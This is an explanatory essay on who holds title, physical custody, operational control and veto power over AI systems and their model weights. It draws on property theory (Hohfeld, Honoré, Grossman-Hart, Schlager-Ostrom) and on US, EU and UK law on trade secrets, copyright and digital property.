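# Ownership, physical custody, operational control and veto over AI systems

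## The parts of an AI system and four ways to command it

Ownership, physical custody, operational control and veto are four kinds of power over an AI system, and four different parties can hold them. One company may own a model while a second owns the computers that run it. A customer may decide what the model does, and a government office may have the authority to shut it down. People, including specialists, tend to call all of this "control". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including both adjusting the system and halting it. That definition is sensible for an engineer who can do both, but in a dispute the party who can halt a system often cannot adjust it, and using one word for both powers obscures what the parties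 are arguing about.

### Weights, chips and requests

A system like ChatGPT or Claude is built around a neural network, a program in which many simple calculating units pass numbers to one another in layers. The strength of each connection between two units is a number called a weight. Developers train the network by showing it billions or trillions of examples and adjusting the weights when the output is wrong, and they end up with a file of these weights. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

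The file of weights is very expensive to make but cheap to copy. It can't run without chips, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a thief still has to pay for computing every time the model answers. For a model that does much of its work when it is used, and has many users, that computing could cost far more than training did. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models from theft, understates this expense when it claims that a competitor could use a stolen copy at negligible extra cost.

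To "serve" a model is to keep it ready to answer requests. Usually, a program called a serving engine loads the weights into the chips' memory once, when it starts, and then keeps running and answers requests as they arrive (*Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, 2026). Requests come in through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends work to another. The serving software sits between the API and the low-level code that drives the chips. *LLM-Emu* (2026) lists its jobs as admission, scheduling, memory management and output processing. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so the engine keeps a working record for every open request, and the record grows with the answer. Many requests share the same chips, and when the chips' memory runs out, the engine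 has to evict some requests (*Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving*, 2026).

The person who runs the serving software decides whose requests go first and can ordinarily read both the requests and the responses. Stopping the software ends the service for every user at once, but the model file stays on the disk and can be loaded again.

Two common ways to change what a model does are fine-tuning and system prompts. Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples, such as a hospital's X-rays, and changes its weights. A system prompt is a standing instruction in plain language that the operator places ahead of each user's message ("Answer only questions about import duties"). It doesn't change the weights, and the operator can rewrite it in a minute. Developers also surround the model with other software, such as filters that block certain inputs or outputs. Bengio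 and colleagues reserve the word "system" for the whole assembly, so GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

With a hosted model, the weights stay on machines run by the developer or a cloud company, and users send text in and get text back. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run the model on their own machines. Bengio and colleagues order the options by openness. A developer can keep a model wholly private, offer it only inside an app, open an API to it, let customers fine-tune it through that API, publish the weights, or publish the training code and data as well. The largest step is publishing the weights, because the developer permanently loses the ability to send a correction to all users at once or cut off a user by closing an account. Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face can take a file down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already saved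 a copy keeps it.

### What different parties can hold

An AI system involves at least eight things that can have separate holders: the weights, the chips, the building, the power supply, the decryption keys, the serving software, the user accounts, and the shares in the company that made the model.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, for example, sells it through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, as two products that a customer could easily confuse. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* compares them item by item. On the Claude Platform, Anthropic runs the serving software, on AWS infrastructure for all newer accounts, and sets each customer's usage limits, while AWS verifies the customer's identity and sends the bill. On the other product, Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the serving software, sets the limits and processes the data. AWS publishes much the same comparison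 and directs customers to Bedrock if they need AWS to be the operator. The customer gets Claude either way, but the choice of product determines which company's staff could throttle the service.

A developer can also offer its model on Bedrock without selling the model or having access to the accounts where it runs. According to AWS's *Data protection*, a guide for Bedrock customers, the developer delivers its model to AWS, which then copies the developer's software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates, one for each developer in each region. The developer has no access to those accounts, so it cannot see the logs, customers' prompts, or the model's replies.

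One party can likewise control an encryption key while another holds the encrypted file. A customer who customises a model on Bedrock can encrypt the result with a key that the customer manages, while AWS holds the file. Bedrock uses the key under a permission, which AWS calls a grant, registered with AWS's key service. The separation is weaker than it looks because AWS also runs the key service. Confidential computing aims for a stronger separation by using hardware that keeps weights encrypted while they are in use, so that even the machine's operator can't read them.

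The building and the electricity are lower layers of the system. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, argues that these now determine who can run AI at scale. Training clusters can need hundreds of megawatts, and air cooling alone becomes impractical once a rack of chips draws more than roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts. Chips without power or cooling are useless, whoever owns them. Cruzes therefore separates legal sovereignty, a matter of jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and carry them out. Cruzes is a network engineer, and the argument mostly concerns regions that want to build capacity. For a model that is already running, it supports only the narrower conclusion that an electricity company can turn the model off but cannot make it do anything.

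Control is also divided within the developer. Training a large model involves so many teams that many people end up with access to the weights, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges, and the company has to control both entry to its buildings and permissions in its software. The shareholders, who sit above the staff, have unequal power. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust that has a part in its governance. Someone who buys an ordinary share gets part of the company's value but very little say over its models.

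### The four questions

One question picks out each form of command.

1. Title: who could win the thing in court?
2. Physical custody: who can touch it?
3. Operational control: who decides what it does next?
4. Veto: who can stop it?

Title is ownership that a court would recognise, whether of a chip, a file or a whole company. Lawyers commonly treat ownership as a bundle of separate rights, so title can have more than one holder. Physical custody is possession of the machines that store or run the weights, whoever owns them. It can be lawful, as when a warehouse stores someone's goods, or unlawful, as when a thief takes them. Usable access is the ability to read or run the weights. A custodian who has only an encrypted copy and no key lacks it.

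Operational control is the power to decide what the running model does from day to day, including which tasks it takes on, which data it may consult and what its system prompt contains. If several people share in these decisions and two of them disagree about what the model should do, the one whose wishes it carries out has operational control. A veto is the power to stop others from acting without one's consent. It lets its holder keep a model from doing anything, but not direct other people or assign the model tasks.

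Any of these powers can be technical or contractual. Technical control works through the system itself, using a filter, a password or a switch, for example. Contractual control relies on a promise that a court would enforce. A developer that wants nobody to use its model for surveillance can prohibit this in the contract, or it can keep control of user accounts and close the offender's. Enforcing the contract is slow, happens only after the misuse, and works only against a party with something to lose. Closing the account takes effect immediately, even if the developer is wrong to do it. Public licences are grouped with contracts here because they too depend on somebody obeying them or somebody else enforcing them.

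*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between technical and institutional control. Technical control concerns whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. This second idea is broader than contract, and it includes a failure that lawyers and engineers both miss, in which a company has a working off switch but no employee who dares to press it.

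Vetoes also differ in their timing. Blocking power prevents a model from being trained, released or started, while halting power stops a model that is already running. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that only blocking power is worth having for decisions that nobody can reverse. The release of open weights is a clear example, because a government can forbid it beforehand but cannot recall the copies afterward. A hosted model can still be halted after release. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that in June 2026 Anthropic itself suspended two of its models for all customers after the US government issued an export-control order. Halting is also more disruptive than blocking, because a model that never started has no users to lose access to it.

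### A customs service, its landlord and two others

Suppose a country's customs service wants help reading cargo declarations and picking containers to inspect. A foreign developer licenses a model to it and sends it a copy of the weights. The customs service has no data centre, so it rents chips and floor space from a landlord, a firm with a hall near the port. No public body in the country may run a large model without approval from the licensing ministry.

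The developer owns the weights under the contract. If the customs service sold a copy, the developer would sue and expect to win. The developer has no connection to the machines, so it does not know whether the model is running at any given time.

Custody belongs to the landlord, whose technicians have the keys to the room. The customs service encrypted the disks and kept the decryption keys, so a technician who walked off with one would have nothing to run. (The landlord has title too, to the chips, which is a reason to ask what "the thing" is before asking who owns it.)

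The customs service has operational control. Its officers run the serving software and write the system prompt, but they own neither the model nor the machines. When they decide on Tuesday that the model should check timber more closely and textiles less, it does so by Wednesday.

The ministry holds the veto. It could have refused the licence at the start, which is blocking power, and it can withdraw the licence now, which is halting power. It has no say about timber. Any of these positions could pass to someone new without affecting the others. For example, if the developer sold its rights to a rival and the landlord sold the hall, the officers would still choose the containers.

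This division holds only while everyone respects the others' rights. If the ministry withdraws the licence and the customs service keeps using the model, the ministry has the right to stop it but no means of shutting it off. It must rely on its influence over the police or the landlord, who can cut the power at the breaker but has no right of its own to do so. Custody therefore gives the landlord a crude veto that nobody granted. The developer can only object in writing. Had it hosted the model itself and given the customs service access through an API, it would have had title, the serving software and its own means of shutting the model off, and the officers would have needed its permission to keep using the model to choose timber.

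The stakes are low in the timber example, but a police force or an army could use the same arrangement, and the people they deal with have no contract with any of the four parties. Governments have begun to act on this. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) was describing a de facto licensing system. A government can do this without owning or housing a model. Yet in the same month Rosenbacke and colleagues argued that different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, that no structure connects them, and that nobody is in a position to say no. The two accounts are hard to reconcile,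 except that, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, governments can regulate only within their borders while the race is global. How much power over other people such a veto gives is a separate question, and the American case is hard to judge by because the administration had not published its framework and outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

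## Ownership as a bundle of rights

The customs service in the timber example legally used a model and chips that it did not own. On the bundle view of ownership, this is possible because an owner can grant rights separately. The view rests mainly on two legal texts written half a century apart, and political scientists and economists have since adapted it to fisheries and firms. It applies easily to a computer chip but only partly to a file of weights.

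### Four legal relations

The law professor Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, complained that judges used the word "right" for several different things and made mistakes by switching between them. He replaced it with four relations, each between two people. Each relation has a correlative, the position of the other person, and an opposite, the position of someone who lacks it.

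| Relation | What its holder has | Correlative | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Another person must do something, or refrain from it | Duty | No-right |
| Privilege | Freedom from any duty to refrain from an act | No-right | Duty |
| Power | The ability to change a legal relation by choice | Liability | Disability |
| Immunity | Safety from another person's power | Disability | Liability |

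The owner of a chip has a claim that a stranger leave it alone, and the stranger has a duty to do so. The owner also has the privilege of switching it on and the power to sell it. She has an immunity against the stranger, who has no power to sell it. She has no such immunity against a sheriff with a court order to sell her goods for a debt. She instead has a liability, which in Hohfeld's usage means only that someone else can change her legal position.

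Hohfeld uses a shrimp salad to show that a person can have a privilege without a claim. The salad's owners tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but they don't promise to let go of the dish. He has the privilege of eating the salad, since he wrongs nobody by doing so, but he has no claim against the owners if they hold on to it. A customer on a free trial of a hosted model is in the same position if the developer has promised no particular level of service. An owner can also have a claim without the privilege. If he promises a neighbour never to eat the salad, he loses the privilege of eating it towards that neighbour, but keeps his claim that the neighbour not eat it. Similarly, a developer that has agreed not to run a dangerous model can still forbid everyone else to run it.

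Hohfeld also distinguished the legal power to do something from the physical ability to do it, and both from the privilege of doing it. A landowner who has promised one person not to sell to another still has the legal power to make that sale, which would be valid but would breach the promise. By contrast, a data centre technician may be physically able to copy a file of weights but have no privilege of copying it and no power to pass title to anyone.

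### Eleven incidents, for a chip and for a file

Hohfeld supplied the types of legal relation but no standard list of what an owner has. Tony Honoré, who held Oxford's Regius chair of civil law from 1971 to 1988 (Hodgson 2012, *Editorial introduction to 'Ownership' by A. M. Honoré (1961)*), provided such a list in his essay *Ownership* (1961). It describes the fullest ownership that a developed legal system ordinarily allows, and has eleven items, which he called incidents. Two of them are burdens. An owner can lack one or another incident and still be the owner. For example, a landlord remains the owner during a ten-year lease.

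Most incidents of ownership combine several of Hohfeld's relations. The right to the capital, for instance, includes a power to sell the thing owned and a privilege to destroy it. *'Standard Jural Relations of Ownership'* therefore argues that the "bundle of rights" is more accurately a group of rights, privileges, powers and immunities, together with their correlatives.

The table below applies Honoré's list to an accelerator (a specialised chip that trains and runs models) and to a file of weights. The entries for the file are based on the assumption that a court would recognise the developer as its owner, whichever branch of law would support that.

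| Incident | Accelerator chip | Weight file |
|---|---|---|
| Right to possess | One holder at a time; the owner can demand it back | Many can hold it at once; getting one copy back leaves the others where they are |
| Right to use | One user's work leaves less capacity for the next | Any number of copies can run, each on its own chips |
| Right to manage | The owner decides who uses the chip and when | The owner decides this in fact only for copies within its reach |
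| Right to the income | Rent | Access fees, until rival copies push them down |
| Right to the capital | A seller no longer has the chip; breaking it ends the matter | A seller can keep a copy; deleting one copy leaves the rest |
| Right to security | Expropriation takes the chip away | Expropriation by copying takes only exclusivity |
| Transmissibility | Passes to heirs or successors | Passes to them, with whatever exclusivity is left |
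| Absence of term | Title has no end date, though the chip wears out | The file does not wear out, though better models overtake it |
| Duty to prevent harm | The owner can lock the chip up | The owner can lock up only its own copies |
| Liability to execution | Creditors can seize and auction it | A buyer at auction also needs the debtor to delete its copies |
| Residuary character | When a lease ends, exclusive use returns to the owner | When a licence ends, the permission lapses but a copy may remain |

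The two columns differ because the file is non-rival, meaning one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004, revised by its editors in January 2026) makes the same point about texts and inventions, which it calls "not crowdable".

Honoré regarded the right to possess, by which he meant exclusive physical control, as the foundation of all the other incidents of ownership. This seems right for a chip. Whoever has the chip keeps everyone else from having it, and an owner who recovers it from a defaulting lessee is back where she was before the lease, apart from some wear on the chip. Model weights are different because many firms can possess copies of the same file at once without interfering with each other. A developer with the only copy does have exclusive control, but it comes from keeping the weights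 secret, as with an unpublished recipe.

Return therefore works badly as a remedy. A developer that recovers a disk from a former customer doesn't know whether the customer copied the file first, and the customer would find it hard to prove that it had not. A court can order deletion, forbid use and award damages. These remedies are useful, but the developer regains exclusivity only if every copy is gone.

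A developer whose model is copied loses less than an owner whose chips are stolen, because the developer can still run and sell the model. The copier does not gain full control, because it needs chips to run the model. Chips are rival, meaning that one party's use of them limits everyone else's, so chip owners keep some control over a leaked model after its developer has lost control of it.

### From authorised user to owner

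Honoré described a full owner, but most people who deal with a resource have only part of the bundle. Two political scientists, Schlager and Ostrom, in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (1992), worked out a scale for them using coastal fisheries. They distinguished five rights:

- access, the right to enter the fishing ground;
- withdrawal, the right to take fish from it;
- management, the right to regulate how people use it and to improve it;
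- exclusion, the right to decide who may enter and how they may pass that right on;
- alienation, the right to sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion.

An authorised user has the rights of access and withdrawal. A claimant also has the right of management, a proprietor adds exclusion, and an owner has all five, including alienation. The rights are logically independent, but people in fisheries often hold them cumulatively in this order.

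The important division is between withdrawal and management, because it separates people who exercise rights from people who decide what those rights are. Alaska's salmon fishers can freely transfer their permits, but Schlager and Ostrom class them as authorised users because the legislature and a commission make the rules. The net fishers of Jambudwip, an island in the Bay of Bengal, are claimants because they have agreed that no crew may set its net directly in front of or behind another's, but they cannot turn newcomers away. A Turkish lagoon cooperative can exclude outsiders, and patrols its boundary to do so, but it cannot sell that authority. In Ascension Bay in Mexico, members of a lobster cooperative sell and barter whole plots among themselves, which makes them owners.

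On Schlager and Ostrom's scale, somebody typing questions into a chatbot is an authorised user. A company that writes its own system prompt and internal rules, but lets the developer decide who may have an account, resembles a claimant. The customs service, which runs its own copy and decides which officers may log in but may not resell the model, is close to a proprietor. The scale fits the serving capacity better than it fits the weights. One customer's requests leave less room on the chips for others, just as one boat's catch leaves fewer fish for the rest, but they take nothing from the file that holds the weights.

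### What the contract leaves out

No contract covers every use of an asset, so somebody has to decide the uses it omits. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) define ownership as the power to decide those uses. An owner has the residual rights of control, which are all the rights over the asset that she has not given away by contract and that no government or other party has taken by force. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of books from a printer and later wants more. If the contract doesn't cover a second run, the owner of the press decides whether there will be one.

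Their formal model has two managers and two dates. At date 0 the managers sign a contract, and soon afterwards each makes an investment, *a*₁ or *a*₂, such as the effort of setting up a well-run plant. The decisions about how to use each firm's assets, *q*₁ and *q*₂, come at date 1. Manager *i* then receives a benefit *B*ᵢ[*a*ᵢ, φᵢ(*q*₁, *q*₂)], where φᵢ captures how both decisions affect firm *i*. The managers can't write the *q*'s into the first contract, because they would have to describe too many possible circumstances. They can only settle who owns each asset, and the owner gets to choose its *q*. By date 1 the circumstances are clear and bargaining costs nothing, so the managers always agree on the efficient *q*'s, whoever owns the assets. But ownership changes how they split the gain and, because they foresee the split, how much each invests beforehand.

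Suppose a second print run would bring the publisher $100,000 and cost $60,000. If the printer owns the press and the two split the gain equally, the publisher keeps $20,000. If the publisher owns the press, it can order the run and keep $40,000. A publisher that expects to lose half the gain will put less effort into finding books that need reprinting, while a printer that has lost its press will put less effort into running it well. Grossman and Hart conclude that one firm should buy another only when control would raise the productivity of its own management more than it would lower that of the other firm's management. The buyer can't avoid the loss by promising to interfere only when that would help, because residual rights are by definition the ones that nobody could specify in advance.

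Suppose the customs service wants to fine-tune its model on ten years of smuggling cases, and neither its licence nor its lease mentions fine-tuning. Under Grossman and Hart's definition of ownership, the developer decides whether the service may alter the weights, and the landlord decides whether it may use the chips for training. Either can refuse, or charge for agreeing. In practice, the officers have the model file and the decryption keys, and could start without asking anyone. Grossman and Hart write that they "do not distinguish between ownership and control", but the difference matters a great deal for a delivered copy of a model, even though it seldom matters for a printing press in the printer's own shop.

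### Where the four forms of command fit

Title corresponds most closely to four incidents of ownership, namely the right to the capital, transmissibility, the absence of a term and the residuary character. On Schlager and Ostrom's scale, it corresponds most closely to alienation. An owner keeps these incidents even after letting everybody else use the thing. Operational control corresponds to the rights to use and to manage, which owners routinely delegate.

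The right to possess something is a claim to hold it, whether or not one has physical custody. An owner whose chip has been stolen still has the right but not custody. The landlord near the port has lawful custody of the customs service's disks, but no claim to keep them once the service asks for them back.

Some vetoes are part of the bundle. An owner can refuse to let anyone use her chip. A firm that has borrowed against a machine may need the lender's permission to sell it, as Grossman and Hart note, and if the firm defaults, the lender can take the machine and sell it. The lender holds a property right called a security interest.

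A regulator's veto is not on Honoré's list. The nearest entry is the duty to prevent harm, which burdens the owner but gives the regulator no ownership. In Hohfeld's terms, the licensing ministry has a power and the developer has a liability, but many legal powers have nothing to do with property. The ministry cannot sell its veto, rent it out or lose it to creditors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an everyday example. The law against shooting people limits what a gun owner may do with her gun, but it isn't strictly a rule of property.

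Enough such limits can, however, change what kind of property a thing is. The encyclopedia's example is a historic building whose owner may use it as a shop, a home or a hotel but may not demolish it. The building is still private property, but if public agencies also controlled most other decisions about it, the "owner" would be more like a steward carrying out society's decisions. Similarly, a developer still owns its model if a ministry can only block the release, but would own it in little more than name if the ministry also had to approve each customer, use and price. Nobody has said how many approvals that would take.

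### The case for exclusion

Several legal theorists think the bundle leaves out what makes property distinctive. James Penner has argued since 1996 that property is a single right, the right of exclusive use, which serves a single human interest in deciding what happens to things without interference. *The Pluralities of Property* (Rostill 2024) sets out the theory and its later changes. The core of the theory is everyone's duty not to interfere with other people's things. The owner also has the power to give the thing away and the power to let others use it, which makes the right "like a gate, not a wall". The right does not include selling, because Penner thinks the power to make bargains serves a different interest.

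Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith, two American property scholars, defend exclusion because it limits how much people must learn about other people's property. A duty that binds every stranger has to be simple enough to obey without reading a contract. A visitor to a data centre needs to know that the chips aren't hers, but not who leased them to whom or for how long. Hohfeld's account fits this poorly, since he split an owner's right against the world into a separate right against every other person. Rostill, who is otherwise critical of Penner, agrees with him in rejecting this part of Hohfeld's account.

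Defenders of the bundle theory reply that a right to exclude, a power to license and a power to give already make a bundle of three. Penner answers that the three belong together because the same interest justifies them all, just as a right to bodily integrity would be useless to someone who could never let anyone touch them. Rostill thinks this answer has grown weaker because by 2020 Penner no longer claimed that there was only one interest, but still insisted that there was a single right.

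According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the central reason for holding the bundle theory is the variety of property in law. Trusts are a good example. In *The Disintegration of Property*, Grey imagines an owner who may leave a piece of land idle. He then puts it in trust, so that a trustee runs it for a beneficiary. Nobody may now leave the land idle, so that part of ownership has disappeared. The trustee can keep strangers off the land but must use it for someone else's good, and even Penner would not call the trustee an owner in the full sense. Other critics, including Larissa Katz and Hanoch Dagan, put less weight on exclusion and more on the owner's power to set the agenda for a thing. On their view, a developer that let a customer direct its model would have handed over something more central to ownership than one that only let the customer store it.

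Model weights are a hard case for exclusion theorists, and Penner's difficulties with intangible things suggest why. In 1997 he tried to explain how a stranger could interfere with a debt, but he later abandoned the attempt. His 2020 account of interference with land and goods covers using a thing, damaging it and ousting its holder. Someone who copies a model and runs it has used the developer's file without damaging it or ousting anyone. A court could still enforce a duty not to use the file, so the exclusion thesis survives as a claim about law. It also correctly identifies what the developer most wants to protect. But the bundle view better describes who holds what once several parties have the file, because the developer's position then consists largely of particular claims against particular people.

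### What a holder can do in fact

Both camps are arguing about legal rights, which the economist Yoram Barzel distinguished from economic rights in *Economic Analysis of Property Rights* (1989). He defined economic rights as a person's expected ability to benefit from an asset by using or exchanging it. Legal rights usually strengthen economic ones, but a person can have either without the other. For example, a thief who can safely use a stolen model has an economic right in it but no legal one, while a developer whose licence nobody obeys has only a legal right.

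The gap between an owner's legal rights and actual control depends on what enforcement costs. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* points out that an asset has many attributes, and that other people can capture some of them when measuring and policing them is expensive. It also notes that theories of residual control assume this problem doesn't arise. Counting chips will reveal that one has been stolen, but counting files won't reveal a theft by copying, because the originals are still there.

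People can also build effective rights without help from the law, but such rights can break down. Schlager and Ostrom describe how the fishers of Valença in Brazil divided an estuary by type of gear and drew lots for the best spots. The fishers had no legal authority to exclude anyone, but for decades nobody else wanted to come in. Then the government arranged loans for nylon nets. Wealthy outsiders bought the nets and hired crews, and the system collapsed in shootings and overfishing.

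In Maine, the state owned the lobster grounds and let anyone with a licence fish, but the men of many harbours cut the ropes on strangers' traps to keep them out. James Acheson and James Wilson compared three defended grounds with three neighbouring undefended ones and found 60 percent more lobsters per trap in the defended grounds. Average incomes were $22,929 in the defended grounds and $16,449 in the others. The income figures come from only 27 men, and the shape of the coast, which made some grounds easier to defend, may account for part of the difference. On Monhegan Island, the lobstermen eventually persuaded the legislature to close their waters from late June to the end of the year, so the state kept intruders out during those months and the islanders did so for the rest of the year.

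## What the law recognises as ownership of model weights

No American, European or British statute makes anyone the owner of model weights as such, although the comparison of a chip with a weight file assumed that a court would treat the developer as the file's owner. A developer therefore has to rely on rights that lawmakers designed for other things. US law has no single right in an AI system, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers. Copyright covers the code and patents cover some methods, while developers protect the weights mainly through trade secret law and contracts. The European Union has a separate right in databases, and England has a recent statute on digital property. Trade secret law suits weights best, but its protection ends if the file becomes public.

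### Trade secrets

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act treats information as a trade secret if it has economic value because it isn't generally known or readily ascertainable, and its holder takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. EU and UK law use nearly the same test. The weights of a closed model easily meet the first part. Rivals would pay a great deal for them, and they remain secret however many people use the model, because users receive only its answers.

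A developer is more likely to fail the requirement to take reasonable measures to keep the weights secret. Chambers lists typical measures, including tiered access, encryption, monitoring for unauthorised extraction, staff training and confidentiality terms. A company that let hundreds of engineers copy the file to their laptops would have a weak case. The requirement also applies to copies that a developer delivers to customers. If the licence in the timber example didn't oblige the customs service to keep the weights confidential, the developer might lose trade secret protection.

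The right needs no registration and has no end date, but it can be enforced only against people who obtained the secret improperly, or who knew or should have known that someone else had done so. The Act expressly permits independent discovery and reverse engineering. A rival will not arrive at the same billions of weights by chance, but it may well discover the same training method and build an equally good model. The first developer would have no claim against it.

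Publication can also end trade secret protection. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them for anyone to download. A court can still punish the person who leaks a secret, but it has little reason to forbid everyone else from using information that is already public. In *DVD Copy Control Association v Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court reversed an order against a man who had republished code for unlocking DVDs, because the code had probably spread too widely to be a secret by the time the trial court made the order.

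Distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, is harder to classify. The distiller never has the weights and learns from answers the developer was willing to sell. This looks like reverse engineering, so the developer's best argument concerns how the distiller obtained the answers. In *Compulife v Newman* (2020), a bot had taken millions of insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could ask for a quote, but a US appeals court held that using a bot to take so many could still be misappropriation. A developer could make the same argument against a distiller that used thousands of false accounts. The analogy is imperfect because the quotes were the contents of the secret database, while a model's answers are not its weights. When Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February 2026 of distilling Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, it announced better detection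 but no lawsuit.

Recent American cases about AI secrets have mostly concerned departing employees. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, but the secrets he took described Google's chips and data-centre software rather than model weights. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that engineers had taken secrets, including source code, when they changed jobs. A judge dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026, with permission to amend it, because it alleged too little about what OpenAI itself had done. A developer whose weights left with an employee would likewise have to connect the new employer to the theft to succeed against it.

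### Copyright in the weights

Copyright would fill both gaps in trade secret law that a leak exposes. It survives publication, and in the US, as Chambers notes, a person can infringe it without knowing or intending to. After the LLaMA leak, Meta sent copyright notices to websites that helped people obtain the weights, but no court ruled on whether Meta had a copyright to enforce.

Copyright probably does not protect model weights. American copyright requires a human author, and it excludes methods of operation however original they are. Chambers concludes that weights are unlikely to qualify because training generates them, and reports that no US decision had squarely established copyright in weights by mid-2026. (Patents don't help either, since bare numbers can't be patented.) The EU Court of Justice held in 2010 that expression isn't original where its technical function dictates it. Wolters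 Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* considers this rule the hardest obstacle for weights.

One argument for protecting model weights is that copyright protects compiled software, which is also numerical and unreadable. Another is that people control training at a high level by choosing the data, the network design, the fine-tuning examples and when to stop. Wolters Kluwer accepts that this might be enough to make them authors.

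But none of these choices determines the value of any particular weight. Engineers who train the same network twice, from different random starting values, get two different files that behave much alike. This weakens the objection from function, because a model's function doesn't determine its weights, but it strengthens the objection from authorship, because nobody chose one set of weights over another. In *Kelley v Chicago Park District* (2011), an American court took a similar view of a wildflower garden in a Chicago park. An artist had selected and planted the flowers, but the judges refused him copyright because the garden owed most of its form to nature.

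Developers have a better argument in Britain, where the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers literary works generated by a computer without a human author. The Act treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author, and protection lasts for 50 years. A developer makes the arrangements for training, but it would still have to show that a file of weights is a literary work and that it is original. Courts now look for originality in an author's creative choices, and that test is hard to apply to a work that by definition has no human author. In 2024 the government consulted on abolishing the rule for computer-generated works.

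### The EU database right

Since 1996 the EU has given database makers a right that requires no creativity. A maker who has invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of them. The right lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment can start a new term.

A database is a collection of independent items, arranged systematically and individually accessible. The Court of Justice treats items as independent if separating them does not affect their value. Wolters Kluwer argues that model weights could meet this definition, because in *Verlag Esterbauer* the Court read it broadly enough to include a topographical map and measured an extracted item's value by its worth to anyone interested in it. The map is a poor precedent for weights because a publisher of cycling guides could use the course of a single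 path, whereas a single weight is useless without the others.

The investment test is no easier to meet. In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill*, the Court held that money spent on finding and collecting existing data counts, but money spent on creating data does not. The Board therefore did not gain the right by drawing up its own lists of runners. Training seems to create weights in the same sense. Wolters Kluwer argues that weights represent information already in the training data, so training amounts to collecting and structuring it. On that reasoning, almost any calculation would be a form of collecting, and the Court's distinction would mean very little.

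If the argument did succeed, the right would extend to modified copies, because someone who fine-tuned the weights would still be reusing a substantial part of them. It would also give open-weight licences some force beyond contract. Henderson and Lemley have questioned how far such terms bind anyone when no property right supports them. But only people and companies based in the EU can hold the right, so France's Mistral could claim it but its American competitors could not.

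### Property in a digital file

A developer might instead argue that the file is its property, as a chip is. English law long made this difficult by dividing personal property into two kinds. Things in possession are tangible objects, and things in action are rights enforced by suing, such as debts. A digital file is neither. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 removes that objection, because a thing can now be the object of personal property rights even if it belongs to neither category.

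Parliament left judges to decide what qualifies under the Act. The Law Commission, the official body whose work led to the Act, was thinking mainly of crypto-tokens. Someone who transfers a bitcoin no longer has it, so a token is rival, as a chip is. In its 2022 consultation, the Commission provisionally concluded that ordinary digital files fall outside the new category because people can copy them. The same objection applies to weights, and trade secret law already protects the secrecy that makes a closed model's file exclusive in practice.

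The Act also does not establish that anyone can possess data. The leading English case is *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), in which a firm that managed a magazine publisher's subscriber database refused to hand it over until the publisher paid its fees. The Court of Appeal held that the firm could not do this. It reasoned that a garage's right to keep a car until its bill is paid depends on possession, and that nobody can possess something intangible. In *OBG v Allan* (2007), the House of Lords had already confined conversion, the usual claim against someone who takes or withholds another person's goods, to tangible things. If English law applied to the timber example, the landlord might be entitled to keep a disk until the rent was paid, but not the file on it.

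New York's highest court reached the opposite conclusion in *Thyroff v Nationwide* (2007). An insurance company had taken back the computers it leased to an agent, along with his customer records, and the court allowed him to sue for conversion of the records. However, he had lost access to them. A developer whose weights someone has copied still has them, so it would find it harder to show that it had been deprived of them.

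### Other people's works inside the weights

Outsiders may also have claims over the file. Developers train models on books, songs and photographs that belong to other people, and a copyright owner can object to the copying done for training or to copies contained in the weights. If only the copying for training infringed copyright, the developer may owe damages but can keep the model. If the weights themselves contain a copy, storing the file is an infringement for as long as it continues. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* criticises courts and commentators for blurring the two, since the copies on disk during the early stages of training are plainly copies, whether or not the finished model contains any. Anthropic settled with authors for about $1.5 billion after a ruling about the pirated books it had downloaded and kept, and it went on using its models.

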